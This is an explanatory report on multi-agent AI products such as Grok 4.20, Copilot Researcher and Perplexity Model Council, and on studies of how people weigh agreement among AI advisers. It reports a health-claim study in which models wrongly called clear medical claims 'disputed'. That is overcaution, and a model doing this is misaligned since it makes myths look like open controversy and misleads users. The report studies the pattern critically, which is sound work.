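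This reply is strong against anyone who wants to learn from a transcript why the leader chose its answer, but much weaker against someone who only wants to see the objections. A transcript that poorly records why a model reached its answer can still contain a fact the user needs. If an agent wrote that a cited regulation had expired, the user could look up the regulation without knowing why the leader ignored the warning.

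### Measuring the discussion from outside

Outside researchers can't run the earlier debate experiments on Grok 4.20 Multi-agent, because those experiments needed each agent's first and final answers, and researchers can read only the leader's answer. If a team of 16 does better than a team of 4, the cause could be the discussion, the extra searches or the larger number of attempts.

Even with the discussion encrypted, a researcher could give the same questions to the team and to a single Grok 4.20, running the single model several times and taking its most common answer. Because xAI reports and charges for total token use, the researcher could give both methods roughly the same budget. This would show whether the team is worth its price on those questions, which is what most customers need to know. It wouldn't show whether the agents' discussion contributed anything, or whether the leader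 overruled a correct majority.

Companies may hide agents' messages to protect their methods. Text in which a capable model plans, delegates and checks work is valuable for training a rival model, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that developers suspect OpenAI encrypts messages in Codex for this reason. It suggests privacy as a simpler explanation, since OpenAI already encrypts intermediate work so that customers can send it back later without OpenAI storing readable copies. OpenAI has not given its reasons. In its documentation, xAI cites only a clean response and the need to preserve context.

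Distillation is a commercial risk, and full transcripts would be more useful to a competitor than final answers. But a company could publish how often its agents' first answers differed, and how often discussion corrected them or made them worse, without releasing any messages. These figures would settle much of the argument about whether the discussion helps. In February, Intelligibberish noted that xAI had published no technical post or paper on the design, and called this unusual for such a significant launch. Even if the encryption is meant to protect privacy, a customer could receive a readable copy along with the encrypted one, as the Codex developer proposed.

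### What builders mean by transparency

People who build multi-agent systems don't agree on who should see the agents' work. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, including software developers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Each had built a multi-agent tool or a prototype that they used at work.

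The participants used "transparency" to mean several things. Some meant a plain statement of what a system can't do, so that users don't rely on it too much. Others meant open code that anyone could run, tests for bias, or documents about the data behind a model. Those closest to this debate wanted to follow what the agents did. One developer wanted to know at every moment what information an agent had, because "that's where some corruption could happen". Another wanted a log that would show afterwards what information the agents had fetched, why they had chosen a tool and how they had interacted.

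Naik and colleagues sort these needs by audience. Developers need enough detail to find faults, users need to understand what the system does and how far to trust it, and auditors need records that show whether it followed the rules. These needs can conflict, because detailed logs may overwhelm users, while a simple summary may leave out what an auditor needs.

One participant thought it was too early for transparency aimed at users and wanted to start with developers. Naik and colleagues attribute this view to three participants, but of the other two, one favoured high-level summaries for users and the other wanted step-by-step logs that both developers and users could follow. A fourth participant proposed that if agents communicate in a group chat, the interface should also be a group chat where users can scroll through every message. A colleague objected that the interface does not have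 to be a chat for agents to talk to each other.

The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust but had little influence on early sales. Customers first want proof that a system works, and ask how it works only once they depend on it. This may help explain why a company would launch a product like Grok 4.20 with so little to inspect. Adding records later is harder for customers who have already built their software around a service without them.

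xAI's arrangement is odd in light of these interviews. The participants disagreed about how much to show users, but they broadly supported giving developers a detailed view. Grok 4.20 Multi-agent withholds that view from developers, so a programmer who gets a wrong answer can't trace the error to the agent that introduced it. The interviews are limited evidence, though. All 13 participants worked for one company and were builders as well as users, and the study did not test whether seeing more of the agents' work led anyone to better decisions.

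### Evans's case for showing the debate

James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who also works at Google, co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study of debate-like reasoning inside single models. In an interview with VentureBeat, he called for "a new interface that systematically exposes internal debates to us". Users would then help settle the answer instead of receiving it finished. He argues that people and AI systems both reason better through debate, and that people also do better when they see an AI system's debate.

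The evidence for these claims is uneven. Many of the experiments on multi-agent debate found that a vote or a single agent with the same budget did at least as well as debate. Showing debates to people has better support, since the readers in Carro and colleagues' study became more accurate. But those were short debates between two agents that wrote for a reader and defended fixed sides. The working notes of 16 agents would be longer and less orderly, and the agents might end up agreeing for poor reasons. Evans did not report testing the interface he has in mind.

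His proposal is part of a broader argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that designers should plan for disagreement, for example by giving an agent the role of devil's advocate. They compare a good system to a courtroom, where judge, attorney and jury are separate roles with their own rules. They also argue that no single intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and propose that some AI systems audit others. Grok's leader combines several of these roles, since it takes part in the research, decides what to keep and writes the only account the customer can read. An independent agent could check that account against the full discussion, but with the present encryption only xAI could run such an agent.

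Evans expects companies with proprietary models to start providing and licensing these debates once they realise the information is valuable. Until then, as VentureBeat points out, businesses that must justify their decisions may prefer models they can run themselves and whose reasoning they can read. OpenAI's saved subagent histories are a small step toward what Evans predicts, though they record delegated work more than debate. xAI's rules for developers had not changed by late November 2026.

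## Copilot Researcher and Perplexity: products that show where models differ

Microsoft and Perplexity both sell tools that show users where models differ. Microsoft's is Researcher, a Copilot agent that searches the web and a customer's work files and writes long reports. On March 30, 2026, Microsoft added two modes, Council and Critique, that combine OpenAI's GPT with Anthropic's Claude. Council shows users where the two models differ. In Critique, one model corrects the other's report, and users receive only the corrected version.

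### One model drafts and another repairs

In Critique, GPT plans the research, searches in several passes and writes a draft. Claude then reviews the draft and writes the improved version that the user receives. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of both modes, Claude uses a checklist to favour reputable sources, check that the report covers the whole request, and require a precise citation for every key claim.

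GPT cannot reply to the review, so this is not a debate. The report also shows little trace of any disagreement. Suppose GPT writes that a supplier holds a safety certificate, and Claude finds that the cited page is three years old. Claude might find a newer source, soften the sentence or delete it. The user then reads the revised report without learning that the certificate was in doubt, which could matter a lot to someone about to sign a contract. Neither the announcement nor the support page mentions a list of the reviewer's objections.

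Claude could also remove a correct claim. In Critique, no other model checks the reviewer's corrections. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it is clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### The DRACO result

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO (Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness, and Objectivity), a benchmark that researchers from Perplexity and several universities introduced in February 2026. It has 100 research tasks adapted from real users' requests, in 10 domains including medicine, law and technology. A judge model grades each report against a rubric written for that task, which covers factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations.

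Microsoft ran the test itself, five times per task, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judge. It took the other products' scores from the benchmark's original paper. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best of them, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Knowledge Hub Media's *Microsoft Critique Explained* gives Critique's score as 57.4, which implies 50.4 for Perplexity. Microsoft's other headline figure, 13.88%, is the same gain as a percentage of Perplexity's score. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

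That gap doesn't measure what the review added, however. The two products differ in their search tools, prompts and models, and any of these could account for several points. A better comparison is with Researcher using a single model, where gauravanand reports these gains:

| What the judge graded | Gain from Critique (points) |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 |
| Presentation | 3.04 |
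| Factual accuracy | 2.58 |

Citations improved too, and all four gains were statistically significant. Critique did significantly better in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic questions and searches for a single obscure fact, where scores varied widely.

These results support the claim that a review improves the reports, but they don't show that the reviewer has to be a different model. GPT might have achieved much of the gain by reviewing its own draft or by spending longer writing it. Microsoft reports neither comparison and gives no token counts.

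Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 graded reports that a GPT model had drafted. Any preference for writing by GPT models would matter most in the comparison with Perplexity, which ran on Claude. It would matter less in the comparison with single-model Researcher if GPT also wrote those reports.

### Two full reports and a cover letter

Council, listed in the menu as Model Council, sends the user's question to GPT and Claude at the same time. Each does its own research and writes a complete report. A third model, acting as judge, reads both reports and summarizes where they agree, where they diverge and what only one of them found. *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, calls this summary a "cover letter". Divergence includes differences in size or interpretation. For example, the cover letter might show that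 both reports predict market growth but one predicts twice as much.

The user keeps both full reports and can check the cover letter against them, which is an advantage over Grok 4.20, where users can read only the leader's account. Checking takes time, though, and a user who reads only the cover letter depends on the judge model to identify every important difference.

Microsoft has published no accuracy figure for Council, and the DRACO result applies only to Critique. Microsoft says users can compare the reports and choose between them "with higher confidence", but has published no data on whether that confidence is justified. Council would be hard to grade with a single score because it doesn't give one final answer. Researchers could instead measure how many of the real differences the cover letter lists, or how often users choose the correct report.

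Both modes began as previews for members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. In August 2026, Microsoft's support page for Council still listed membership as a requirement. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* lists the same requirement for Critique. Users also need a paid Copilot licence, and an administrator has to allow Anthropic's models. Once the administrator has done so, Critique is the default and Council is an option in the menu. Administrators can't turn on only one of the two modes.

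### Perplexity merges three answers

Perplexity, an AI search company, had launched its own Model Council a month earlier, in February 2026. It sends a question to three models at once. CIOL, a technology news site, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples. A separate synthesizer reads the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer that marks where the models agreed and where they diverged. According to Tax Heal's May 2026 guide, *Perplexity’s “Model Council”*, users can switch extended reasoning on or off for each model. The guide lists the feature as available to Max plan subscribers on the web and to users with credits in Perplexity Computer, another of the company's products.

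| | Microsoft's Critique | Microsoft's Council | Perplexity's Model Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT drafts, Claude reviews | GPT and Claude, separately | Three models, separately |
| What the user reads | One corrected report | Two full reports and a summary | One answer with agreements and conflicts marked |
| Who settles a conflict | Claude | The user | The synthesizer where it can, otherwise the user |

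Perplexity's answer is quicker to read than two reports, but what the user learns depends more on the synthesizer. If two models date a law to 2019 and the third to 2020, the synthesizer might flag the difference, or it might give 2019 without comment. A user who sees no flag therefore can't be sure that the models agreed.

The models in both councils never read each other's work, so neither council is a debate. One reader who commented on Microsoft's announcement wanted the models to criticise each other's proposals, revise their own and then vote. Experiments on debate suggest that this may make the votes less independent. Batra and colleagues found that three agents that had debated at length were worth little more than one independent vote. Separate answers at least let the user compare responses that no discussion has influenced.

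### Three models and 90 shared verdicts

Perplexity's launch listing on Product Hunt, *Model Council in Perplexity*, promises a "higher-confidence answer" that highlights consensus and conflicts. The natural way to use such a product is to trust the points on which the models agree and check the rest. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg tested this approach on health claims in *Scientific Reports*.

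Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* describes a study in which researchers collected 108 claims on five subjects popular on the Russian internet: vaccination, genetically modified food, fitness and healthy living, alternative medicine, and vitamins. With the help of medical specialists, they labelled each claim true, false or disputed. Ten language models then judged the claims in Russian and English. The researchers used four sets of instructions, varied the randomness setting and repeated each request three times, for a total of about 90,000 judgments.

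The three strongest models gave the same verdict on 90 of the 108 claims, but 31% of those shared verdicts contradicted the experts. The researchers called this a "consensus mirage".

Newsinfo's *Три головы хорошо, но не в случае с ИИ* also reports that a vote among the three models was right on 67.6% of all the claims. That is about as good as one reliable model alone. The vote was right on 73 of 108 claims overall, including 62 of the 90 with unanimous verdicts (69%). If both figures describe the same set of verdicts, it was right on 11 of the other 18 claims (61%). Unanimous verdicts were then right only about eight percentage points more often than split ones, and 18 claims are too few to be sure of even that difference.

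Most of the errors were claims that the models wrongly called disputed. They gave that label to nearly 60% of claims, while the experts had given it to only 26%. For example, the experts had marked as false the claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar. The models called it disputed, reasoning that someone might drink the tea with sugar or honey, which the claim hadn't mentioned. When the models answered "true" or "false", they were right 87% to 96% of the time.

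Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья* adds that 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts were "disputed" where the experts had a definite answer. So the 31% error rate mostly reflects too much caution rather than shared belief in a falsehood. That is less alarming but not harmless, because it can make a medical myth look like a scientific controversy, as Dmitry Beskromny, a communications consultant quoted in the article, points out. The line between "false" and "disputed" is also partly a matter of judgment, and other specialists might have classified some claims differently.

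In this study, three models agreeing that a claim was false gave much better evidence than three agreeing that it was disputed. For users of a council, which verdict the models agree on therefore seems to matter as much as whether they agree.

### How shared errors produce agreement

The study's numbers are very far from what independent errors would produce. Suppose each of the three models is right on 68% of the claims. If their errors were independent, all three would be right on 0.68³, or 31%, of them. All three would be wrong on 0.32³, or 3%. Even if every error fell into the same wrong category, the results would look like this:

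| Out of 108 claims | Expected with independent errors | Found in the study |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree and are right | About 34 | 62 |
| All three agree and are wrong | At most 4 | 28 |
| The models split | At least 70 | 18 |

The models agreed far more often than they would have if their answers were independent, and the largest relative excess was in agreement on wrong answers. A shared tendency to answer "disputed" would have this effect, because all three models would make the same mistake on the same claims. Some of the excess also comes from claims that were easy or hard for every model. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a shortage of disagreement that remains after adjusting for differences in claim difficulty and model accuracy. No one has made that adjustment here.

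Models can share errors for several reasons. Beskromny mentions overlapping training data and similar tuning, and warns that different brand names don't guarantee different grounds for an answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) adds memorised rules of thumb and a preference for certain positions in a list of options. If several models favour the first option when unsure, they will agree on it regardless of its content.

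Shared errors can also make a larger panel's unanimity less reassuring. In a hypothetical set of yes-or-no questions, every model gets the same 5% wrong. On the other 95%, each model is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. Three models then agree on the right answer for 0.95 × 0.9³, or 69.3%, of all questions. They agree on the wrong answer for the shared 5%, plus about 0.1% by coincidence. Their unanimous answers are therefore right 93.1% of the time.

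With ten models, that figure falls to 86.9%. Ten independent models rarely all agree on other questions, even when most of them are right, but they still agree on every trap, so traps make up a larger share of the unanimous answers. Without traps, three unanimous models would be right 99.9% of the time, and ten would almost never be wrong.

### Looking for reasons to doubt an agreement

A system can test agreement between agents before showing it to the user. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes such a test for multiple-choice medical questions. When all the agents give the same answer, a model acting as a sceptical medical expert writes two to four search queries to find evidence against it, such as exceptions or updated guidelines. The agents then read the search results and answer again, under instructions to change their answer only if the evidence warrants it.

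Between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Without the evidence, the instruction changed no answers. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Llama abandoned all 127 of its unanimous answers when asked to name one reason each might be wrong. Having evidence to weigh seems to matter, although the two studies also used different prompts and questions.

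The test catches only a minority of the errors. If 100 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, and 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones changed, the system would flag 20 wrong answers and 36 right ones. About 36% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers, so the flag is a useful warning. But 80 of the other 944 answers, or 8.5%, would also be wrong. A council product that added this step could reasonably mark the flagged answers as doubtful, but it couldn't present the rest as verified.

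### How often a good panel splits

When models vote independently, even a very accurate panel will often disagree. The other half of the usual advice, to be suspicious when models disagree, therefore needs correcting.

The formula for at least one dissenting vote on a yes-or-no question, 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, gave 91.2% for five advisers who are each right 60% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, it gives 27% for three advisers and 41% for five, while the majority becomes more reliable:

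| Advisers, each right 90% of the time | At least one dissents | At least two votes on each side | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | Impossible | 97.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 61% | 23% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | Over 99.999% |

A user who moved from a panel of three to a panel of five would see disagreement about 50% more often, but the majority's error rate would fall from 2.8% to 0.9%. Choosing the panel that agrees more often would therefore mean choosing the less accurate panel of three.

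Sasahara and colleagues focus on the third column. They count a panel as visibly divided only if each side has at least two votes, because a single dissenting vote may be one adviser's mistake, and research on conformity suggests that people respond differently to a lone dissenter than to a group. Under this definition, if advisers are right at least 80% of the time, a right majority is more likely than a visible split in a panel of any size. With less accurate advisers, splits become at least as common as right majorities once the panel is large enough. That happens with 6 advisers who are each right 60% of the time, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%.

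Adding advisers past that point still makes the majority more accurate, and a divided panel can have a correct majority. Designers can use the threshold as a guide to the panel sizes at which to test different displays, but it is only approximate because it assumes that every question is equally hard. A panel that averages 70% may be nearly guessing on half its questions and very accurate on the rest, which can reverse the comparison.

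### What a particular split means

Users are right to trust a close vote less, even though good panels often split. If the advisers are independent and equally accurate, how reliable the winning answer is depends only on the vote margin, not on the size of the panel. An answer that wins by one vote is only as reliable as a single adviser's. If each adviser is right 90% of the time, an answer that wins by three votes, such as four to one, is right 99.9% of the time.

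In a less extreme case from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Users are therefore right to trust a narrow majority less, and a label that says only "models disagree" leaves out the vote count, which users need most. In a three-model council like Perplexity's, any split on a yes-or-no question is two to one, so the majority wins by only one vote.

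Microsoft's Council has only two models, so there is no majority when they differ. On a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The user has to find out another way, such as by checking the sources each report cites.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, such as Sasahara and colleagues' example of whether a policy is fair. Council's cover letter can mix differences of judgment with factual ones, since two reports may weigh the same facts differently.

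Research reports also contain many claims, so some disagreement is almost certain. Suppose that GPT and Claude each write a report covering the same 20 yes-or-no claims, and each is right on 90% of them, with independent errors. They would differ on 3.6 claims on average, and would agree on all 20 only 2% of the time. They would both be wrong on an average of only 0.2 claims, so a user who checked every difference would find, on average, 90% of the errors in either report.

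Now suppose that both models are as accurate as before, but they share half of their errors. Each is still wrong on two claims, but on average one of those wrong claims would appear in both reports. The reports would differ on only two claims, so they would look more consistent, and the cover letter would list the shared error as a point of agreement.

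## What people do when they are shown agreement or disagreement

Products such as Microsoft's Council leave users to decide how much weight to give agreement or disagreement between models. Several experiments have measured how people do this. The advisers in these experiments gave fixed verdicts or argued for positions that a program had assigned, rather than debating freely. The results therefore apply most directly to displays of separate answers, and only indirectly to debates.

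### One, three or five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in Japanese with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind. Some read short profiles from old US census data and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again.

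For each case, people first made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, one after another, and made a final prediction. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. People's first predictions were right 64% of the time.

The advisers were decision trees, small programs that sort cases by applying a series of simple tests. GPT-4o turned the three features that mattered most to each verdict into a short explanation. No tree received another's verdict, so these panels resemble a vote or a council more than a debate.

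On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one, a difference of about one and a half answers out of 50. On the dating task, the median score rose from about 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending.

People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one adviser in any task. The difference was close to significant on the dating task (p = 0.064), and each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

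If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. But the trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and the real figures were lower. This overlap, and not only how people used the advisers, may partly explain why five advisers brought no further gain.

### Following right advice and keeping right answers

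Final accuracy doesn't show whether people changed their minds at the right times. To measure this, Tsuchiya and Baba used only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice (the majority's answer, if the panel was split). They measured how often people switched when the advice was right, and how often people kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong. Someone who always followed the advice would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

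These are the results for panels of three:

| Task | Panel | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split | 37% | 65% |

On the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. With a split panel, they switched 46% and 40% of the time, respectively. They were about twice as likely to switch when the panel was unanimous, but they were still poor at telling when they should. On the other two tasks, people facing a unanimous panel gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones.

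Following a unanimous panel more readily makes sense if unanimous panels are right more often, as they were here. Unanimous advice from three advisers improved accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks but not on the income task. This is probably because people's first answers on the income task were already good when the advisers were unanimous. Following unanimous panels more readily helped people overall, but it also led them to abandon right answers when the whole panel was wrong.

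On the income task, people followed the majority of a five-member panel less often as that majority shrank. They switched to right advice 99% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 80% when it split four to one and 31% when it split three to two. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answers 20% of the time against a unanimous panel, 51% against a four-to-one split and 68% against a three-to-two split.

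A single dissenting adviser weakened the majority's influence on the other tasks. Counting right and wrong advice together, people who disagreed with the panel on reoffending switched 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 38% when one adviser dissented. On dating, the rate fell from 65% to 42%. After a four-to-one split, people's final predictions were still more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks.

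After a three-to-two split, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. On the income task, people's average confidence also fell, from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and hesitation. A one-vote majority of independent advisers is no more reliable than a single adviser, but that doesn't explain why people improved after two-to-one splits and not after three-to-two splits. Confusion may have contributed, or the cases that divided five advisers may have been harder.

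### Social pressure or counting votes

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people followed a united panel partly because they felt pressure to conform and partly because they treated its answers as votes. One participant wrote that repeated similar opinions felt "pressuring", while another described deciding by majority vote to change an answer.

The evidence that people switched because they felt pressured is fairly weak. Participants' average ratings of how pushy the AI felt were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. People who felt more pressure switched more in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance. People would also switch most often for a unanimous panel if they felt no pressure and only counted votes.

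Another 88 participants saw three advisers made to look like people, with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance on advice did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the plain panel.

### When agreement means nothing

In those panels, agreement indicated that the advice was good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when agreement is not a reliable sign of good advice. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers.

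The AI adviser, GPT-5.1, judged each listing three times, once from the photographs, once from specifications such as mileage and age, and once from everything together. It saw the asking price each time. All participants received the verdict based on everything as advice, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. Some participants in each half also received written explanations.

Each person judged 16 listings. The researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether to trust the advice, although participants did not know this.

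| Partial verdicts | Display | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the partial verdicts agreed made people follow the advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree made almost no difference.

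Showing agreement still improved people's scores because the AI was usually right. Out of 100 listings on which the partial verdicts agreed, the advice was right on 75 and wrong on 25. The display led people to follow right advice about 6.9 more times and to catch about 3.1 fewer errors, for a net gain of 3.8 right decisions. If the AI had been right on only half the listings and people had behaved the same way, the display would have led to a net loss of 1.7 right decisions. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time.

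Across all the listings, the partial verdicts raised accuracy by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Written explanations raised it by about three points, a statistically significant gain, mainly because they led people to follow correct advice more often. The explanations had no measurable effect on how often people rejected wrong advice.

Mishra and colleagues describe disagreement as a potentially useful signal that people failed to use. But ignoring it was reasonable in this experiment, since the advice was just as likely to be right when the partial verdicts disagreed as when they agreed. People did reject wrong advice more often when the verdicts disagreed (46.5%, against 31.2% when they agreed). A smaller difference appeared among people who couldn't see the partial verdicts, so something about the listings themselves may have made the errors easier to spot.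 The comparison also uses only eight listings of each kind for which the advice was wrong.

It is still unknown whether people would use a disagreement that did predict errors. The participants never learned which of their decisions were right, so they could not learn what a disagreement meant.

Too little trust was also a larger problem here than too much. Anyone who had followed every piece of advice would have scored 75%, but even the best of the four groups averaged only 66.9%. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

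### Adding a model that dissents

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) found that showing a second model's opposing view, without naming either model, reduced overreliance. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless explain why people ignored disagreement by citing this study as evidence that adding "per-model attributions" to a signal of disagreement can increase overreliance.

In that experiment, 178 people read 20 hotel reviews and judged which were genuine. A model gave a verdict on each review. For some participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict, called "attributions". Another group saw the same verdict and attributions, followed by a line stating that another model predicted the opposite, with that model's own attributions.

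People who saw the opposing verdict agreed significantly less often with the first model's errors. The extra text alone doesn't explain this, because another group saw words for and against from a single model and relied on its errors more. No group saw only a notice that the models disagreed, so the experiment can't show what the highlighted words added.

Showing people the opposing verdict did not reduce their accuracy, but in this study it could hardly have done so. Reingold and colleagues had chosen reviews on which the first model was right only 60% of the time, and people without AI help were right 61% of the time, so following the model and ignoring it would have led to almost the same score. People who saw both verdicts agreed with the first model about as much as people who had never seen its verdict, so the opposing verdict seems to have largely cancelled the first model's influence.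 If the first model were much more accurate, losing that influence could lower people's accuracy.

Disagreement was also unusually frequent. The two models differed on only 10% of the reviews in the full test set, but the researchers chose all 20 reviews from that 10%, so participants who saw the other model's verdicts saw a disagreement every time. Occasional disagreement might have a different effect.

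In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that second opinions can make people distrust good advice. In two experiments, 428 and 516 people saw an AI model's recommendation and judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Those who always saw a second opinion as well accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more right ones, and in the first experiment their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Labelling the second opinion as another person's or another AI model's made no difference, which suggests that its content mattered more than its source.

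Many of the second opinions disagreed with recommendations that were right, so in a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let some participants decide when to ask for one. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising for an optional display, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone who had the option, because people who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in other ways. When the researchers included everyone, the results looked much like those of the first two experiments.

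### Watching agreement grow

In these experiments, people made a single final decision about each case. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead tracked people's opinions through a longer conversation. In that study, 127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States discussed two statements in a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was a matter of preference, such as whether online meetings are more efficient than meetings in person.

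Participants rated each statement from −50, for strong opposition, to +50, for strong support. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did so before the chat and after each of four rounds of messages. A program set the agents' positions according to each person's first answer:

- In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the person throughout.
- In the minority condition, one agent opposed the person and two agreed.
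- In the diffusion condition, the chat began in the same way, but one of the supporting agents changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual statements, opinions moved further in the majority condition than in the diffusion condition after every round, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, and further than in the minority condition after the last two rounds. The minority and diffusion conditions did not differ significantly. On matters of preference, opinions moved much less and the conditions made no difference.

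These figures measure how far opinions moved in either direction, so they include people whose original view became stronger. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, they found no reliable differences between the conditions for either kind of statement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unanimous opposition changes people's opinions than that it moves them toward the opposing view. It also didn't test whether discussion made people more accurate, since the agents in the majority condition opposed participants' views whether those views were right or wrong.

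In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee report that on factual statements, people's confidence rose faster in the majority condition than in the minority condition. By the end, it had also risen more in the diffusion condition than in the minority condition. They suggest that people see agents gradually changing sides as accumulating evidence.

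The agents in the diffusion condition changed sides only because the program replaced their prompts. A user who reads the transcript of a real debate would often see a similar sequence of changes, since Batra and colleagues found that nearly all divided groups became unanimous in long debates. Some agents in a real debate may change their answers for good reasons, but seeing them change could raise a reader's confidence whether or not the reasons are good.

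The growing agreement did not convince everyone. Some participants became suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why, and some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men". Others checked the agents' claims and became more certain of their original opinion.

### Tested and proposed displays

Designers who want to use these results have to choose how many answers to show, when to show them and what to say about them. Experiments have tested only some of the options:

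| Choice | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advisers | One, three and five, by Tsuchiya and Baba | Adjusting the number to the task and the user |
| Order and timing | A second opinion always shown or available on request, by Lu and colleagues | Delaying signs of agreement until users have reflected |
| Showing disagreement | An opposing verdict with its evidence, by Reingold and colleagues; partial verdicts, by Mishra and colleagues | Showing partial verdicts only when they conflict; highlighting minority views |
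| Explaining a split | Not tested in these studies | Explaining why the answers differ and what that means for reliability |
| Stating that models are not independent | Not tested in these studies | Showing which tools, memory and sources agents share |

Three advisers are a reasonable starting point, but the evidence comes from short yes-or-no predictions. More advisers can also influence people more, whether or not the advice is right. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that groups of agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. According to Lee and Lee, this effect was strongest with three agents, the same panel size that helped people most in a different experiment.

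None of these studies compared showing all the answers at once with showing them one after another. Tsuchiya and Baba showed them one after another, and participants had to identify the features each adviser had relied on before they could continue. This probably made participants read more carefully than users of a commercial product would. Mishra and colleagues showed the partial verdicts together, but their task and advisers were too different for a comparison of the two studies to show whether the presentation made a difference.

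Mishra and colleagues suggest hiding partial verdicts that agree, because showing agreement made people miss errors. But users might soon learn that no notice means agreement. The idea also works only if disagreement predicts errors in the particular product, which its developers would have to measure first.

If disagreement does predict errors, an interface could tell users how often. A message such as "when these models disagree, the answer is wrong 40% of the time" (an invented figure) would give users a reason to check, without leaving them to guess how likely an error is, as "the models disagree" does. Mishra and colleagues also propose explaining the conflict. In their experiment, one explanation covered only the car's visible condition in the photographs and the other covered only the technical data in the specifications, so neither told people why the two verdicts differed.

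Tsuchiya and Baba propose arranging the advisers' reasons so that users can compare them easily. They also suggest letting the advisers debate before showing users a consensus or a summary of the arguments for and against, but warn that this could filter out too much disagreement. This matters because debate tends to produce unanimity, and their participants were least able to resist wrong advice when it was unanimous.

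A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanations will be enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who received an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their average confidence was almost the same in all three conditions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7), as was their reported reliance on the system. They were more confident when the system's stated certainty was higher. But these are people's own reports, which may not match how they used the advice, and the experiment tested the uncertainty of one system, not disagreement within a panel.

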